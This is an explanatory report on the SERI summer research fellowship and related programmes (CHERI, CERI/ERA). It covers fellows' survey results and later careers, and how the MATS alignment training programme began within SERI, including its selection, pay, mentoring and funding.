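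CHERI had wanted to test whether meeting in person for part of the programme would bring most of the benefits of spending the whole summer together. It apparently did for contacts and a sense of community, but fellows who were in person throughout scored about a point higher on enjoyment than the others.

The effect of meeting in person is hard to separate from the effect of the programme. Among respondents, almost all CERI fellows were in person throughout, almost all CHERI fellows were partly in person, and only SERI had a fairly even mix of all three formats. The fully remote group must therefore have come almost entirely from SERI, while the groups that did much better included most of CERI and CHERI. If SERI was worse at helping fellows get to know each other, the results would look much the same. Likewise, CERI fellows' higher enjoyment could be due to living together in Cambridge or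 to something else that CERI did well.

Comparing SERI's fellows with each other would avoid some of this problem, but the groups would be tiny and would differ in other ways. SERI could not help with visas, so remote fellows were more likely to live abroad, several time zones from their colleagues, and perhaps had less use for American contacts.

Still, meeting in person probably explains much of the gap. CHERI and CERI chose different kinds of people and ran very different summers, but their fellows left with similar numbers of contacts. SERI's remote fellows also had more people to meet, yet their four contacts equal about an eighth of the other 32 fellows, while ten is nearly half of the other fellows at CHERI or CERI. For an organiser who can't afford to house everyone for ten weeks, a week together at the start looks like good value.

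Women made up between 14% of respondents (at SERI) and 30% (at CERI), and the imbalance seemed worst in technical AI safety. Meeting in person would not by itself have fixed this shortage. Women enjoyed the programmes as much as men did, felt equally part of the group and could ask as many people for favours. But 14% of even a full SERI cohort is fewer than five people, so the survey could have missed quite large differences between women and men.

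### What fellows went on to do

SERI does not seem to have published any follow-up of its fellows' careers, so nobody can check whether an estimate of 0.8 was realistic. A few individual fellows' careers are publicly documented.

The clearest example is Lennart Heim, an electrical engineer who was a fellow in 2021. His paper *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) studied how much computing power developers use to train AI systems. Using data on 45 systems, he estimated that the amount used in leading training runs had doubled every 6.2 months since 2012. In 2018, OpenAI had estimated a doubling time of 3.4 months. Heim's estimate implies that the amount grew nearly fourfold each year, while OpenAI's implies more than elevenfold.

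Heim spent roughly 300 hours on the project and described it as a way to test his interest in the topic and his fit for it. He also credited one of his two mentors, Michael Andregg, with nudging him to reconsider his research interests and learn more about AI and computing power. He was still working on the subject in June 2023, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, when Wiblin and Harris (2023) released the podcast interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*. He researched it at the think tank RAND from January 2024 to December 2025, according to RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*.

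Sage Bergerson, whose 2021 paper on inverse reinforcement learning came out of the fellowship, also moved towards this subject. AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Sage Bergerson* records a $2,500 grant in March 2023 for part-time work on a paper about unequal access to computing power in universities and companies. The paper's lead author, Tamay Besiroglu, had been Bergerson's mentor at SERI. The fellowship may have led to a lasting working relationship, the benefit many fellows in the joint survey valued most.

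The summer is plausibly linked to the later work in both cases, but these are only two of more than a hundred fellows. They are easy to find because they kept publishing or winning grants in the field, and fellows who left it would be much harder to trace. Heim was also helping to organise CHERI during his fellowship, so he was not new to the field. When Founders Pledge recommended SERI to donors, it noted that the initiative may be only one of many influences on a student's career.

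There is more information about the other two programmes. CERI's fellowship later became ERA, which published profiles of six former fellows in 2023. One of them, Iyngkarran Kumar, thought it "highly likely" that he would not have had his current job without the fellowship. Another, Charlie Harrison, was unsure about staying in the field. ERA warned that the six were neither a representative sample nor proof of its impact. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* now lists 27 people at organisations such as the UK AI Security Institute and RAND. ERA chose them from more than 200 fellows.

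Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covered 647 profiles from nine programmes, including ERA and Pivotal (formerly CHERI) but not SERI. About 80% of the former fellows seemed to be working in AI safety. Clay called this figure directional because he had no formal definition of AI safety work and judged the profiles quickly with the help of AI tools. He also found people through LinkedIn, where those who have left the field have less reason to mention an old fellowship. About 20% of the ERA fellows and 15% of the Pivotal fellows went on to another fellowship, compared with 11% across all nine programmes. For many people, then, a summer fellowship was an early step towards a job, though Clay left open how many would have entered the field without it.

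## How MATS began inside SERI, and whether the fellowship was its precursor

In autumn 2021, soon after its second summer fellowship, SERI started another research training programme called MATS, which then stood for ML (machine learning) Alignment Theory Scholars. MATS trained people to do AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. It has since left SERI and grown far larger than the fellowship, which people sometimes call its precursor. The fellowship came first, but there is much less evidence that MATS grew out of it.

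### A trial with one mentor

MATS began with a six-week trial that started in late October 2021. Oliver Zhang, Evan Hubinger and Victor Warlop announced it on 5 December, when it was nearly over, in a post preserved in Longterm Wiki's *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*. Hubinger, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, was the only mentor.

The organisers asked the mentors of AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course run from Cambridge, to recommend promising participants, then interviewed those recommended. There was no open call. They paid the people they chose to work ten hours a week on alignment theory, by which they meant reasoning about the problem from first principles rather than running experiments. Participants worked through Hubinger's reading list. Each then wrote a clearer and fuller version of an existing piece of research from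 a selection Hubinger had made, usually a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers.

The organisers planned to publish 10 to 15 of these posts between 7 and 17 December. They invited readers to vote and comment, but Hubinger decided who would go on to new research. Those he chose had two months to work on a problem from his list, alone or in a team, with a possible extension if he thought their research was good.

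This was a more demanding test than either of the fellowship's selection methods. Rewriting a difficult post shows whether an applicant understands someone else's ideas, whereas a 500-word proposal shows whether they can find a good research question. Hubinger could also judge people on about 60 hours of paid work. But someone who explains ideas well may not be good at coming up with them.

Ryan Kidd, who now runs MATS, took part in this first round after completing a physics PhD in Australia. He recalled in a June 2024 talk that there were five participants, and repeated that number in February 2026 on the podcast Into AI Safety, adding that all five came from the Cambridge course. Five is hard to reconcile with 10 to 15 posts if each participant wrote one. Most likely, 10 to 15 people did the trial and five reached the research stage, so between a third and a half would have advanced.

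The organisers wanted to help people who had finished a reading group go on to work on alignment as a job. Open Philanthropy gave the programme three grants through BERI, totalling $195,000.

### The summer 2022 programme

MATS held an open call for its second round, with a deadline of 15 May, later extended by a week. According to the announcement, *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (2022), the ideal applicant knew as much about alignment as someone who had completed the Cambridge course, had technical research experience and was strongly motivated to work in the field. Applicants could apply to several mentors, but had to answer a separate set of questions for each.

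From 6 June to 1 July, participants were to spend about ten hours a week on reading and online discussion of one research agenda. They would then do a two-week "research sprint" with a mentor to test whether mentor and participant suited each other. If it went well, they would come to Berkeley for eight weeks of intensive research, from 25 July to 16 September. SERI offered $6,000 for completing the reading and the sprint, and $16,000 at the end of the Berkeley phase. It also covered accommodation, office space and other expenses.

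The organisers described alignment research as "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers had not yet settled on the right questions or methods. They therefore wanted to support several agendas, so that one mistaken idea would not make them all fail. They thought people learned alignment theory fastest by working one-to-one with a mentor, and that reading alone was worse for many. They generally preferred scholars (MATS's term for participants at the time) to spend the first few months on the mentor's agenda rather than their own. Scholars could then act as research assistants in return for some of the mentor's time.

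The organisers designed most of the programme around their belief that mentors' time was the main constraint. They would rather turn away a strong applicant than admit a weak one, because a weak scholar would take up time that someone else could have used better. They were also willing to change the programme to suit mentors, who could leave whenever they wanted.

One commenter on the announcement worried that this would deter cautious students, because a student who gave up other plans for MATS might learn in mid-July, when most internships would be half over, that there was no place for them in Berkeley. The commenter suggested replacing the single sprint with two or three shorter ones under different mentors, like the rotations in some PhD programmes, so that a student would miss out only if every mentor said no. They also suggested that SERI promise other paid work, such as summarising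 AI safety research, to anyone without a mentor. They thought the existing design was fine if more than 90% of participants continued, few of them would suit more than one project, and a two-week sprint was much more valuable than a one-week one.

This is a strong objection, because the organisers themselves listed low risk tolerance among the ordinary barriers that kept capable people out of the field. The $6,000 would have offset some of the risk, since it was 80% of what SERI's summer fellows earned in ten weeks. But the announcement did not include an estimate of how many people would continue, and in the trial the share who continued was probably no more than half. Rotations, however, would have taken more of the mentors' time, because each mentor would have had to introduce several people to a project.

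MATS gives the online part of the summer 2022 programme as five weeks rather than six, and counts 31 scholars and 7 mentors in the cohort, or more than four scholars per mentor. In the next round, mentors were to spend one to two hours a week with each scholar. At that rate, a mentor with four or five scholars would have spent four to ten hours a week with them. This supports the organisers' view that mentors' time was scarce, and shows how much the programme depended on choosing the right mentors.

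Kidd chose the mentors in 2022. He told Into AI Safety that he mostly picked people whose writing had influenced him or who were often around the Berkeley offices where he worked. He later thought this was an arbitrary way to help determine the future of a field. For summer 2026, MATS had 30 advisers review 275 mentor applications.

### Two SERI programmes in the same summer

All ten weeks of SERI's 2022 fellowship fell within the dates of MATS, and both programmes brought people to Berkeley. The fellowship planned to gather everyone in one place from 25 to 31 July, which was also the first week of MATS's Berkeley phase. The two programmes were similar in size but differed in almost every other way.

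| | SERI's fellowship, 2022 | MATS, summer 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 33 | 31 |
| Subject | AI, biosecurity, nuclear war, climate change and field-building | AI alignment |
| Selection | Short written answers and an interview with a cause area manager | Questions from each mentor, then a two-week sprint |
| Mentor's role | Advised a fellow after admission | Helped choose the scholar and usually supplied the research agenda |
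| Pay | $7,500, or $750 a week | $6,000, then $16,000, or $2,000 a week in Berkeley |
| Participants from abroad | Remote, unless they could already work in the US | In Berkeley, on a visitor visa |
| Further funding | None known | Possible, at the mentor's discretion |

MATS also paid more per hour. If scholars worked 40 hours a week during the sprint and in Berkeley, both stages of MATS paid $50, compared with just under $19 for the fellowship. MATS probably had to pay more because it wanted people with technical research experience, who could have earned a lot in industry. The gap has since narrowed. MATS now pays $1,250 a week and the fellowship $800, although MATS also provides housing in Berkeley.

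MATS also cost more overall. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,008,127 for the second cohort, or about $32,500 per scholar. The equivalent figure for the fellowship was about $12,000. Neither figure comes from full accounts, but an organiser copying MATS would probably need a much larger budget than the fellowship's.

Mentors had a say in whom MATS selected, which reduced the risk of a bad match. It may also have favoured applicants who already thought like the mentor, whereas applicants to the fellowship did not need to know any particular researcher's work. Kidd says MATS has always looked for the people it can turn most quickly into research leaders, rather than those it can change the most. CHERI, the Swiss programme, chose some newcomers because it thought it could change them more.

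SERI offered its fellows no help with visas, yet MATS planned to bring international students to Berkeley on B-1 visas, which are for business visitors. This difference is surprising because the same initiative ran both programmes in the same city. For the following round, the organisers explained that scholars could use B-1 visas because MATS was an educational seminar and independent research programme. MATS says it now arranges J-1 exchange visas instead. SERI has not explained why the fellowship, whose fellows were mostly remote that year, could not do something similar.

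Further funding matters because few people can finish a substantial research project in eight or ten weeks. Scholars who impressed their mentors in 2022 could hope to continue without finding another job first, but neither this nor outside funding was guaranteed. The call for the next round suggested that scholars might later apply to the FTX Future Fund, whose parent company went bankrupt less than a month after applications closed. MATS now offers its own extensions of 6 to 12 months and accepts about 80% of the fellows who apply for them.

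### Was the fellowship a precursor?

One reason to consider the fellowship a precursor to MATS is that SERI created both programmes and BERI handled grants for both. Open Philanthropy also wrote that its first MATS grants followed "our May 2021 support". It did not name the grant, but it was probably referring to the $210,000 it recommended for the fellowship's stipends, which Good Ventures lists as awarded in May 2021.

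Even if the match is right, it is weak evidence that the fellowship was MATS's precursor. Open Philanthropy often mentions earlier grants to the same recipient. For instance, it wrote that the fellowship grant followed its January 2020 support for BERI, which doesn't imply that the fellowship grew out of BERI's work at the time. Open Philanthropy also classified the fellowship grant under global catastrophic risks in general and the MATS grant under risks from advanced AI.

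A shared organiser may be a stronger link between the fellowship and MATS. Jeyapragasan credited a student organiser called Oliver with running much of the 2021 fellowship. This may well have been Oliver Zhang, who co-founded MATS that autumn, though a shared first name is not proof. If so, he used his experience of running one remote research programme for SERI to start another. Zhang and Warlop offered in December 2021 to publish the story of how MATS began, but they do not seem to have done so.

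Kidd's first-hand account starts a little later, because he joined as a participant. He visited Berkeley during the first round, met the organisers and told them how he would have run it, and they invited him to help with the next one. Zhang then left to help found the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. Warlop stayed for one more round, and Christian Smith joined Kidd as co-director. In its staff biographies, MATS credits Kidd with independent alignment research "for the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative", which most likely means the MATS trial and the research that followed rather than the fellowship. Smith studied at Stanford, but there is no sign that he was a fellow either.

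Only one fellow has a documented connection with MATS. Lennart Heim, who studied computing power as a fellow in 2021, later spoke at MATS seminars. Others may have become MATS scholars, but this is hard to check because SERI has not published full lists of its fellows or mentors.

The fellowship carried on after MATS began, which is the main evidence against calling it a precursor. It ran alongside MATS in 2022, with a similar number of people and a much wider range of subjects, and it was running again in 2025, after MATS had left SERI. MATS also got its first participants from a Cambridge course and its first research agenda from Hubinger, not from the fellowship.

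The apparent break in 2023 and 2024 makes this less clear. MATS was growing fast just as the fellowship disappeared from public view. By its own count, MATS had 58 fellows and 17 mentors in the winter of 2022 to 2023. For that cohort, Open Philanthropy recommended grants of $2,047,268 to BERI and $1,538,000 to AI Safety Support, another charity that worked with SERI on MATS. Together these were about nine times the grant for the 2022 fellowship. MATS may have drawn away organisers or money that the fellowship needed, but no one involved seems to have said so. MATS also could not have replaced the fellowship's work on nuclear war or climate change.

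It is therefore fair to call the fellowship a precursor to MATS if that only means an earlier programme at the same organisation, but misleading if it suggests that the fellowship turned into MATS. The fellowship had already given SERI a willing funder, a way to pay researchers through BERI, and probably an experienced organiser.

### MATS after SERI

MATS left SERI gradually. Open Philanthropy still named SERI as a partner in its grants for the fourth cohort in June 2023, but by that October AGI Show's *Accelerated training to become an AI safety researcher w/ Ryan Kidd* introduced the programme as "previously 'SERI MATS'". In its November 2023 grants, Open Philanthropy named only AI Safety Support as BERI's partner. BERI was the fiscal sponsor, the charity that legally receives a project's money, until 2024, according to MATS's *Financial Transparency*. MATS became a charity in its own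 right around the time of its summer 2024 cohort, which had about 90 fellows and 40 mentors, according to *Guang-Yuan Hao*, MATS's profile of one participant. By summer 2026 there were 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of the programme's page. Since late 2021, 631 researchers have taken part, and according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 75% of alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. MATS received about $20.9 million in cash donations in 2025, roughly 96% of it from Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy. In autumn 2026 MATS added a track in biosecurity, another of the SERI fellowship's original fields.
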